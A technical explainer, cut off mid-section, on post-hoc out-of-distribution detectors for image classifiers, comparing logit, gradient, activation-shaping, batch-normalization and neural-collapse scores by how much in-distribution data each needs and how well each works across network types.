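# How much in-distribution data out-of-distribution detectors need

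## What out-of-distribution detectors take from in-distribution data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a test that runs alongside a trained classifier and flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Most classifiers have no "none of these" answer, so they assign every image to one of the classes they know. If a hospital's network sorts scans into ten diseases and a patient has an eleventh, the network still returns one of the ten, possibly with high confidence. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this kind of misdiagnosis as a reason for wanting a detector, which can flag the scan for a doctor to review.

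Before adding a detector, the hospital has to know what data the detector requires. Some detectors require only the trained network. Others need statistics from many example scans, or a permanent store of examples, which the hospital may not have if it bought its network from a company that doesn't share the training scans.

### Inputs, scores and thresholds

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that produced the classifier's training set, whether or not the classifier was trained on them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of "other" in earlier work and proposed that a distribution is OOD when almost all of its probability falls in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. Their example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier. In most benchmarks,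 the OOD images show things the classifier has no label for. A blurred photograph of a dog has unusual pixels, but "dog" is still the right label, so Zhang and colleagues count it as ID. When they mixed such images into the ID test data, every current approach had serious trouble. A hospital that replaces its scanner will produce images with this kind of change.

The detectors discussed here are post-hoc, which means that an engineer adds them to a finished classifier without retraining it. They use numbers that the network already computes. The last linear layer receives each image as a vector *a* of *d* numbers, the penultimate activations, which many papers call features. The size *d* is 512 in the small image classifiers that *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) used, and between 768 and 2,560 in the larger ones that *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) compared. The last layer multiplies *a*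 by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias vector *b*. The result, *Wa* + *b*, contains one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

A detector reduces some of these quantities to a single number, the score *S*(*x*), where a higher score means more in-distribution. It then applies a rule:

- accept *x* as ID if *S*(*x*) ≥ τ
- reject *x* as OOD if *S*(*x*) < τ

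The number τ is the threshold. Some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, give high scores to OOD inputs instead, which only reverses the inequality.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states the same rule as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that *x* came from the ID distribution, and the alternative is that it came from some member of a family of other distributions. The hospital can collect more scans of its ten diseases, but it cannot collect a fair sample of everything else, so it has to rely mostly on ID data to set up a detector.

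### Measuring a detector

The main metric is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. For example, if four ID inputs score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four OOD inputs score 7, 4, 2 and 1, the ID input scores higher in 13 of the 16 ID–OOD pairs. The AUROC is therefore about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

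A second figure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC and FPR95 can give rather different impressions of the same detector. On one ImageNet classifier, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.7% for their own score against OpenImage-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs. The FPR95 was 22.6%, which means the detector still accepted more than a fifth of those photographs.

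FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive, so the figures are comparable only between papers that use the same convention. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

To build test data, researchers treat one whole dataset as in-distribution and several others that share no classes with it as out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD* (2022) collected many of these pairings into a shared benchmark, and version 1.5 revised them.

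| ID set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K, or simply ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

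Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID classes, while far-OOD inputs do not. For the two CIFAR sets, which consist of small photographs of objects and animals, the OOD sets are sorted by content. The near sets also show specific objects, while the far sets show digits, surface patterns or scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors handled them. Near-OOD on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", and detectors should be expected to do worse on it. The gap is still large. The energy score, a detector that needs only the logits, reaches an AUROC of 89.47% on ImageNet's far-OOD sets and 75.89% on the near ones.

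### Three uses of ID data after training

Training the classifier requires ID data, and every post-hoc detector benefits from that training. After training, a detector can need ID data again at three points.

ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before it computes a score, uses ID data in all three ways. Sun and colleagues set the cap at a percentile of the activations that ID images produce, so the score depends on a statistic of ID data. To choose the percentile, they compared the FPR95 of seven options, from the 10th to the 99th, with images of random noise standing in for OOD inputs. This comparison also requires ID images, since FPR95 is calculated from both. The third use is setting the threshold, which they say is typically chosen so that a high fraction of ID data, such as 95%, passes.

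When a paper describes its detector as free of training data, it usually means that the detector computes its score without that data. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes a score from the classifier's weights and the input's activations, and recommends the method for settings where privacy rules out access to the training set. But the threshold is still set to accept some high proportion of in-distribution (ID) data, so a user needs some ID inputs to choose it.

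The second use, tuning, is just as easy to overlook. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) extend a table by Liu and colleagues and mark whether each detector needs ID access, needs ID labels and has tunable settings. They mark two well-known methods, ASH and SCALE, as needing no ID access but having tunable settings. Neither method's score contains ID statistics, but each depends on a percentile that researchers tune on held-out data, including OOD images. The table has no column for the threshold, but nearly every detector in it would be marked as needing one.

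This omission doesn't affect AUROC benchmarks, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold. If we add 100 to all eight scores in the example above, the AUROC is still 81%, but any threshold chosen beforehand becomes useless. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare some forty methods in their main results without setting a threshold for any of them. FPR95 does use a threshold, but an idealised one, which the evaluator sets using the ID test scores themselves. These scores come from exactly the right distribution, and from 9,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 45,000 for ImageNet.

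A user in the field has no such set and cannot reuse a threshold from another classifier either. Guglielmo and Masana report that ID images have an average energy score of 9.09 on their CIFAR-10 classifier, while *OOD* images average 12.31 on their ImageNet classifier. A threshold that worked on the CIFAR-10 classifier would therefore accept most of the OOD images on the ImageNet one. So even a detector with no ID statistics in its score normally needs a calibration set, meaning held-out ID samples from which the user sets the threshold or computes statistics.

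### What kind of ID data

Dividing "access to training data" into four properties is more useful than treating it as one, because a detector can have strict requirements on one property and loose requirements on another. Papers often treat it as a single requirement that a detector either has or lacks.

The number of samples a detector needs depends on what it computes. A thousand images provide many activations for estimating one percentile, but if they are spread evenly over ImageNet's thousand classes, they provide only one example for estimating each class mean. Wang and colleagues' claim that post-hoc methods in general still rely on all the training data is therefore too strong. Liu and colleagues more carefully write "at least a portion", and Guglielmo and Masana found that a few samples were enough for their own method to improve on the plain energy score.

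Some detectors also need labels. A detector that computes a mean for each class has to know which class each sample belongs to, but one that uses a percentile of all activations can compute it from unlabelled images. For the hospital, the need for labels may well matter more than the number of samples, because routine work already produces unlabelled scans, while a specialist has to spend time labelling them.

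It also matters whether the samples must come from the training set or may be held out, because the company that sold the hospital its network may refuse to hand over the training scans. The hospital can still gather scans of its own. Guglielmo and Masana compared the two sources on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and got nearly identical results from training images and from unlabelled images new to the network. This is encouraging, but they tested one method, which averages over many activations. Held-out data may be better for setting thresholds. Networks tend to fit their training images more closely than new ones, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images may accept fewer than 95% of new ID inputs.

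Finally, detectors differ in whether the user must keep the data after setup. A percentile can be computed in one pass over the samples, and the user can then delete them. A detector that compares each new input with stored examples must keep something derived from every example. Privacy is the usual reason this matters, and Liu and colleagues add that commercial networks are often black boxes with confidential training data. It also matters when the network itself changes. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, studied classifiers that learn new classes in stages. Each stage shifts the activations, so earlier statistics no longer describe the network, and detectors that rely on them must be recalibrated every time. Being able to delete the data is therefore less useful to a user who expects to retrain the network.

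### Four grades of dependence

Gupta and colleagues sort the fourteen post-hoc detectors in their benchmark into eight that are data-agnostic and six that are data-dependent. This division suits their purpose, but it groups a detector that stores one number with a detector that stores the activations of every training image. Four grades separate such cases better. The right-hand column shows how much each example detector stores for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 penultimate activations and 50,000 training images.

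| What the score needs from ID data | Example | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Energy score | 0 |
| A few numbers | ReAct | 1 |
| Class means with a covariance matrix | Mahalanobis distance | 267,264 |
| Stored examples | Nearest-neighbour distance | 25.6 million |

The third figure is ten means of 512 numbers each plus a 512 by 512 matrix. The fourth is 512 numbers for every training image, assuming the user stores them all. The threshold adds one number to each row, including the first.

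Detectors in the first grade keep nothing from ID data. They are sample-free if choosing their settings also requires no samples, so that the score depends only on the trained network and the input. The energy score is sample-free, but ASH and SCALE usually are not, because researchers tune their settings on samples.

The grades measure how much in-distribution data a detector needs, not how well it works. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance, which stores millions of numbers, had a higher AUROC than the energy score on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets (90.64% versus 87.58%) but a lower one on ImageNet's (71.10% versus 75.89%).

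## Detectors that read only the network's response to one input

Detectors in the first grade score each input using only the activations, logits or probabilities that the trained network produces for it. The hospital could therefore start scoring scans as soon as it receives the network, without first collecting other scans.

These detectors depend heavily on the network instead. Most rely on some difference between ID and OOD inputs that researchers observed in a handful of standard classifiers. On a classifier without that difference, a few do worse than guessing.

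### Scores computed from the logits

Let *z*₁, …, *z*_C be the logits for C classes, and let *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) be the softmax probability of class *k*. Four common scores use only these values.

| Detector | Score | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max *p*ₖ | The largest probability |
| Maximum logit | max *z*ₖ | The largest logit |
| Energy | log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) | All the logits |
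| GEN | −Σ *p*ᵞ(1 − *p*)ᵞ over the M largest probabilities | The M largest probabilities |

The maximum softmax probability is the standard baseline. A classifier tends to be more confident about familiar images, so a low top probability suggests an OOD input. However, the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both give a top probability of 97.6%.

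The energy score keeps that level, so it is 5.02 for the first set of logits and 10.02 for the second. It always lies slightly above the largest logit, and it behaves much like the maximum logit when one class dominates. Many papers define energy with a minus sign and then reverse the sign to get the score, as Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) do in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

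GEN uses the probabilities again, but not only the largest one. The term *p*ᵞ(1 − *p*)ᵞ is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is one half. The sum is large when the network divides its probability among several classes, and the minus sign turns a large sum into a low score. Suppose one image gets the probabilities (0.90, 0.10, 0) and another gets (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The maximum softmax probability is 0.90 for both. With M = 3 and γ = 0.5, GEN gives the first image −0.60 and the second −0.74, because the second image's remaining probability is more spread out. A smaller γ gives more weight to small probabilities, and at γ = 0.1 the scores are −1.57 and −2.26.

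GEN requires the user to set γ and M, so it is sample-free only with the default values. The other three scores have no settings.

### Scores that use gradients

ODIN adds two steps to the maximum softmax probability. It first divides every logit by a temperature T, which flattens the probabilities when T is large. It then finds which direction of change in each pixel would raise the top probability, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and runs the altered image through the network again. The score is the top probability for the altered image. The shift is meant to raise this probability more for ID images than for OOD ones.

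ODIN's two steps each have a setting, the temperature and the size of the pixel shift. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, searched temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and two sizes of pixel shift, and picked the best combination on held-out ID and OOD images. ODIN needs no samples only if the user skips this search and accepts the default settings, which someone else chose using their own samples. Krumpl and colleagues warn that researchers typically tune default settings on networks trained with a standard recipe, so the defaults may not suit the user's network.

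ODIN is also slow. When Guglielmo and Masana timed detectors on 10,000 images, ODIN took 4.9 times as long as the energy score. The extra computation did little to improve detection in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's average AUROC was 86.3%, lower than the 89.8% for the plain maximum softmax probability.

GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its output uniform, with the same probability for every class. More exactly, it takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, computes its gradient, and adds up the absolute values. For the weights of the last layer, calculus reduces this to a simple product:

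Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ| × Σₖ |*p*ₖ − 1/C|

The first factor is the total size of the activations, and the second is how far the probabilities are from uniform. An input scores high if it produces large activations and a confident prediction.

Guglielmo and Masana tested these scores on two ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and the usual test case in this field. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the five ImageNet OOD sets.

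| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| GEN | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| Maximum logit | 84.3% | 77.5% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| GradNorm | 83.3% | 40.8% |

The choice of score hardly matters on ResNet-50, where all five fall within about three points of one another. On the transformer, they span more than 40 points, and GradNorm ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs more often than not.

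The softmax and GEN scores maintain their performance on the transformer, while the maximum logit and energy scores perform worse. Only the last two change when the same amount is added to every logit. One possible explanation is that the transformer's logits share a common level that varies between images for reasons unrelated to whether an image is OOD. The softmax would remove this variation, but the energy score would keep it. These averages can't confirm the explanation, but they show that the energy score's advantage over the softmax on ResNet-50 doesn't extend to every network.

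GradNorm also performs poorly on small convolutional networks. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, its AUROC was 54.4% against CIFAR-100 and 55.4% against Tiny ImageNet, barely better than guessing. The energy score reached 86.4% and 88.8% on the same pairs.

### Pruning and scaling the activations

Another group of detectors changes the penultimate activations before the last layer turns them into logits, and then usually computes the energy score as before. ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues introduced, removes most of the activations. For each input, it works as follows:

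1. Sort the input's own activations and find their *p*-th percentile.
2. Set every activation below that value to zero.
3. Leave the remaining activations alone (ASH-P), replace them all with one constant (ASH-B), or multiply them by a common factor (ASH-S).

In the first step, ASH sets its cut-off at a percentile of each input's own activations, whereas ReAct uses a percentile of activations from many ID images. If one image's activations are all twice as large as another's, its ASH cut-off is twice as high, and ASH keeps the same positions in both. This is why Djurisic and colleagues can say that ASH needs no statistics from training data, although researchers still tune the percentage *p*.

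SCALE, a later method, uses the same cut-off but prunes nothing. It computes the ratio

*r* = *Q* / *Q*ₚ

where *Q* is the sum of all the activations and *Q*ₚ is the sum of those above the cut-off. It then multiplies every activation by exp(*r*). ASH-S uses the same factor but applies it only to the activations it keeps.

Suppose a network has five activations, an image produces (4, 3, 1, 1, 1), and *p* is set to keep the two largest. Then *Q* = 10, *Q*ₚ = 7 and *r* = 10/7, so the factor exp(*r*) is about 4.2.

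| Method | Activations after shaping |
|---|---|
| ASH-P | (4, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-S | (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0, 0) |
| SCALE | (16.7, 12.5, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2) |

The constant in ASH-B is the original total, 10, divided by the number of survivors.

Because the last layer is linear, multiplying all the activations by 4.2 also multiplies *Wa* by 4.2. SCALE therefore scales the logits, apart from the bias *b*, and multiplying the logits directly would give nearly the same score. The factor can help separate ID from OOD inputs because it differs from input to input.

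The factor depends on how evenly an input's activations are spread. A second image with activations (3, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) also has a total of 10, but its top two make up only 5.5, so *r* is 1.82 and the factor is 6.2. If both images had logits of (6, 2, 1) and the biases were zero, each would have an energy score of 6.0 before scaling. After scaling, the first would score 25 and the second 37. SCALE thus gives higher scores to inputs with flatter activations, which improves detection if ID inputs tend to have flatter activations than OOD inputs.

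Shaping worked very well on the networks that researchers first tried. Djurisic and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against four OOD sets: one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures. The energy score had an average AUROC of 86.2%. Pruning alone raised it to 89.0%, and ASH-S, which removed 90% of the activations, raised it to 95.1%. ASH-S also lowered the FPR95 from the energy score's 58.4% to 22.8%. The improvement is surprising because ASH-S deletes so many activations, but Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks represent an image in far more detail than classification requires, so a detector can safely discard most of that detail.

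Their OOD sets didn't include near-OOD ones, which are harder. Guglielmo and Masana report results for ResNet-50 on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. On average in their results, SCALE raises the energy score's AUROC from 89.5% to 96.5% on far-OOD sets and from 75.9% to 81.3% on near-OOD sets. It adds only about 5% to the running time.

The theory behind SCALE has weaker support than these results. It assumes that ID activations have a higher average relative to their spread than OOD activations do. Under that assumption, there is a percentile at which the top activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, as in the flatter of the two images above. Guglielmo and Masana found the assumption false for three of four standard benchmark classifiers. For those three, they calculated that pruning should separate ID from OOD better than scaling over a broad range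 of percentiles.

Yet SCALE had a higher AUROC than pruning alone on three of the four classifiers, including at least two where its assumption fails. Tuning may explain this, since a search on OOD images can find a percentile at which scaling still helps. A user without OOD images to tune on has less reason to expect the same result.

### Negative activations

In all the examples so far, the activations are zero or positive. ResNets ensure this with ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. With no negative values, *Q* is at least *Q*ₚ, so the ratio *r* is at least 1 and scaling always enlarges the activations. When two of five activations survive, the scaling factor is between 2.7 and 12.2.

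Many newer networks use other functions that let negative values through. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight of them can have negative penultimate activations. If such a network produces (4, 3, −2, −2, −2), the top two activations are the same as in the first example, but the total is now 1. The ratio drops to 1/7 and the factor to 1.15, so SCALE hardly changes the activations. If the last three values were −3, the total would be −2 and the factor 0.75, and SCALE would shrink the activations. In these networks, the factor depends mostly on how far the negative values cancel the positive ones, so it no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

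Guglielmo and Masana compared the shaping methods on eight pairings of dataset and network. Only the first four networks in the table have rectified activations.

| Dataset and network | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
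| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 63.2 | 47.5 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 32.6 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 16.9 | 65.3 | 26.9 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 22.3 | 52.6 | 22.7 | 68.6 |

*Average AUROC over each dataset's OOD sets, in %.*

SCALE beats the energy score by more than six points on ResNet-50 but trails it by almost four on ViT-B/16. ASH-S falls to 22.7% on ViT-B/16, far below chance, which means that it usually scores an OOD image higher than an ID image and would tend to reject ID images instead of OOD ones.

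The comparison favours the shaping methods, because Guglielmo and Masana tuned the percentile for each of them on held-out OOD data and reported the best configuration, while the energy score had nothing to tune. So part of SCALE's lead on ResNet-50 may come from information about OOD inputs that a real user would not have. The failures on the other networks are more convincing because they happened even with this help. Guglielmo and Masana were promoting a rival detector, which uses an average of ID activations and scored 81.5% on ViT-B/16, but bias in its favour is unlikely to explain gaps of 50 points.

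Pruning seems to cause most of the performance loss on the transformer. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failures to the ratio *Q*/*Q*ₚ, but the ratio cannot fully explain them, because ASH-P never computes it and does as badly as ASH-S, while SCALE does compute it and loses far less. The pruned activations are already close to zero in a rectified network, but in the transformer they include the most negative values, which may matter as much to the classification as the most positive ones. Setting them to zero could change the logits drastically.

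Rectification doesn't guarantee that shaping will work, either. On CIFAR-10, where the network is a ResNet with no negative activations, all four shaping methods have a lower AUROC than the plain energy score, and ASH-B's is more than 12 points lower.

A user can check for negative activations without collecting a dataset. The network's documentation should name the function applied before the last layer, and running a single image through the network will usually show whether that function outputs negative values.

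### Dependence on the training recipe

Two networks with the same architecture and training images can behave differently if their developers trained them differently. Krumpl and colleagues studied this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. One version used the original training recipe. Others used heavier image augmentation, adversarial training (which trains a network to resist deliberately altered images), contrastive learning (which first trains it to recognize which images are alike), or newer recipes designed for higher accuracy. In one group, the convolutional filters had random weights.

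They ran 21 detectors on every version. The eight OOD test sets included the usual near- and far-OOD sets, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

Krumpl and colleagues describe all 21 detectors as sample-free, but they use the term more loosely than we do here. Their list includes Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, which need ImageNet training images to compute their scores. Only eight detectors compute scores without ID statistics: maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, GEN, ODIN, GradNorm, ASH and SCALE. The researchers tuned four of these, GEN, ODIN, ASH and SCALE, on held-out ID and OOD images.

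Earlier work had often found that more accurate classifiers make better OOD detectors. In this study, average AUROC rose with accuracy only up to 76.2%, the original network's accuracy. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, mostly because of adversarially trained networks that were poor at both tasks. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, which is close to none. It is therefore safer to conclude that accuracy above 76.2% is nearly useless for predicting how well OOD detection will work, though Krumpl and colleagues describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall.

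A training recipe that makes a classifier more accurate can also make it worse for OOD detection. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of a training image, produced a classifier with 77.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 89.7%, averaged over the detectors and OOD categories. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match, produced a slightly more accurate classifier, at 78.6%, but its average AUROC was ten points lower, at 79.7%.

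Krumpl and colleagues trace such losses to training recipes that discourage overconfidence, including CutMix. These recipes compress the activations and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Detectors that use the output or rely on a particular pattern of activations are affected most, because the recipes change those quantities.

The effect also varies by detector. The researchers used an analysis of variance to split the variation in AUROC by source. The category of OOD data accounted for 34% of it, as expected, since some OOD images are harder to detect than others. The interaction between network and detector accounted for the next largest part, 21%, because the best detector for one network was often a poor choice for another. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, on which every detector does poorly, the interaction's share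 rose to 33%.

SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors across the 56 networks, at 5.15, but its results varied widely. Like ASH and ReAct, it performed at or near its best on the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the designers of these methods unintentionally fitted them to the one network everybody tests on. SCALE's average rank also depended on tuning its percentile with OOD images, so it may not hold for a user who has to keep the default.

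The simplest scores also confuse difficult images of known classes with images of unknown ones. When Krumpl and colleagues compared OOD images only with ID images that the network had classified correctly, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.7%. Against misclassified ID images, it dropped to 67.7%, because the score partly detects mistakes. If the hospital's network is unsure which of its ten diseases a scan shows, a low softmax score may lead a doctor to check the scan, which is useful, but it doesn't mean the patient has an eleventh disease. Nearest-neighbour distance had a much smaller gap, with AUROCs of 89.1% and 84.0%.

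The study covers one architecture, ResNet-50, though a smaller trial with vision transformers supported the main findings. ResNet-50 has rectified activations, so these differences are in addition to the failures that occur with negative activations.

For networks with unusual or heavily regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or detailed activation statistics. The three examples they name all need ID data to compute their scores. This is a problem for the hospital, which may have no training scans and may not know how the vendor trained the network. The hospital can run the energy score or SCALE immediately, but it would need labelled examples of both ID and OOD scans to find out whether either suits the network.

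## Training-set information already stored in the network

Training leaves some statistics of the training set in the network's parameters, so a detector can use them without access to the data itself. A hospital that bought a network without the vendor's training scans may still have averages computed from those scans.

Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, introduced the term sample-free for detectors that use no ID or OOD samples. They assume white-box access, meaning the user can read every parameter and intermediate activation. Of the detectors at the time, they counted only the maximum softmax probability and ODIN with its default settings as sample-free. They studied this strict setting partly to learn how much information about the ID distribution a normally trained network contains.

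### Batch normalization statistics

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, contain batch normalization layers. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel shows how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position in the image. During training, a batch normalization layer updates a running average of each channel's mean and variance after every batch of images. The trained network uses the final averages to standardize the channels of new images, subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation.

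Over many ID images, the values in a standardized channel should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Begon and Geurts measure how far a single image departs from this. Let *M*_c and *S*_c be the mean and standard deviation of channel *c* over all positions in one image, after standardization. With N channels in the whole network, two of their scores are:

- mean departure: −(1/N) Σ *M*_c²
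- spread departure: −(1/N) Σ (*S*_c − 1)²

Begon and Geurts leave out the minus signs. In a network with three channels, an image with channel means of (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) would have a mean departure score of −0.02, and one with (1.5, −0.8, 0.3) would score −0.99. A third score depends on the share of channels whose variance is improbably high or low.

Begon and Geurts tested these scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD sets included random noise, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and scenes (LSUN).

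| OOD set | Mean departure | Spread departure | Extreme variances | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 89.3 |
| SVHN | 80.3 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 91.9 |
| MNIST | 94.0 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 90.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.4 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 92.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.2 | 55.0 | 66.8 | 87.1 |
| LSUN | 22.7 | 47.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |

*AUROC in %, averaged over three training runs.*

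The batch normalization scores detect noise almost perfectly, and two of them beat the softmax on house numbers, but they are nearly useless on ordinary photographs. The mean departure score of 22.7% on LSUN is far below chance, so a CIFAR-10 image usually departs further from the network's running averages than an LSUN image does.

This can happen because a running average describes the whole training set, and a single ID image may be far from it. Begon and Geurts also computed the mean departure score on the raw pixels, using the mean and standard deviation that standardize the network's inputs, and its AUROC on Gaussian noise was only 7.9%. The noise had about the same average brightness as the training set, so each noise image was closer to the average than a typical photograph, which may be bright or dark. Something similar may happen deeper in the network. A picture of a horse may activate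 some channels far above their average over all ten classes, while a picture that resembles none of the classes stays closer to the average.

Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 don't have these statistics because they use layer normalization, which standardizes each input by itself and keeps no running averages.

### Weight vectors in place of class means

The last linear layer has one weight vector *w*ₖ for each class. Apart from the bias, the logit for class *k* is

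*w*ₖ · *a* = ‖*w*ₖ‖ ‖*a*‖ cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between the weight vector and the activations. Training raises the logit of the correct class, partly by making this angle smaller. The weight vector can therefore stand in for the class's mean activation, which a user would otherwise have to estimate from labelled examples.

Begon and Geurts score each image by the cosine of the angle between its feature vector and the predicted class's weight vector. On a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the median cosine was 0.69 for CIFAR-10 test images and 0.42 for Tiny ImageNet. On the ResNet-50 above, the score's AUROC was 88.4% on Tiny ImageNet and 92.0% on LSUN. These AUROCs are much higher than those of the batch normalization scores but less than two points above those of the maximum softmax probability.

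Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a stronger connection between weight vectors and class means. They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late stage, four things happen, which they call neural collapse:

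- The activations of training images from the same class converge to their class mean.
- The class means, after subtracting the mean of all activations, become equally long and equally spaced. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- Each class's weight vector aligns with its centred class mean.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combined two of these properties. Let μ be the mean activation over the whole training set and μ_c the mean for class *c*. When variation within the class disappears, *a* approaches μ_c, so *a* − μ approaches μ_c − μ. Since μ_c − μ also aligns with the weight vector,

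*a* − μ → λ*w*_c

where λ is the length of the centred class mean divided by the length of the weight vector. The weights thus provide the direction of each centred class mean, but not the overall mean μ or the factor λ.

Subtracting the overall mean matters because rectified activations are never negative, so all class means point in roughly the same direction. Suppose a network has two activations with an overall mean of (10, 10), and one class has a mean of (12, 8) and a weight vector of (1, −1). The cosine between the class mean and the weight vector is only 0.20. Subtracting the overall mean changes the class mean to (2, −2) and raises the cosine to 1. Begon and Geurts don't subtract the mean, so neural collapse supports their angle score only loosely.

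Liu and Qin's detector, NCI, centres the features by subtracting their training mean, μ. It therefore isn't sample-free, although a user could estimate μ from unlabelled in-distribution images. NCI multiplies the cosine between the centred feature vector and the predicted class's weight vector by the length of that weight vector, and can add a term that raises the score when activations are large.

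Without the extra term, NCI's average AUROC was 90.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% for the energy score and 92.2% for nearest-neighbour distance. On ImageNet, it was 84.4%, about the same as the energy score's 84.0%. Adding the term, with its weight tuned on images of random noise, raised the ImageNet average to 88.6%. Liu and Qin attribute NCI's dependence on this term to weaker clustering in the ImageNet network.

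Neural collapse happens gradually, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, so a given network's weights and class means may be only partly aligned. Partial alignment can be enough for an angle-based score. By epoch 50 of training on CIFAR-10, Liu and Qin's detector already had an AUROC of 94.4% against SVHN, compared with 91.3% for the maximum softmax probability.

A score that depends on exact positions is more fragile. On ImageNet, Liu and Qin also tried the distance between the centred activations and the rescaled weight vector λ*w*_c, using training data to estimate λ for each class. This distance gave an average AUROC of 75.2%, while the plain cosine reached 83.3% with less ID data.

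Collapse on the training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 doesn't show it on test images. Since a deployed detector scores only new inputs, Liu and Qin's result about training activations motivates their score but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class, cutting some datasets down to do so. The hospital's ten diseases are unlikely to be equally common, so it can't infer from these experiments how closely its network's weights match the class means.

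### Reconstructing activations from the classifier's weights

Wang and colleagues use all the weight vectors together. Their detector, Classifier-based Feature Reconstruction (ClaFR), assumes that ID activations lie mostly along the directions that the last layer uses to distinguish classes. It works as follows:

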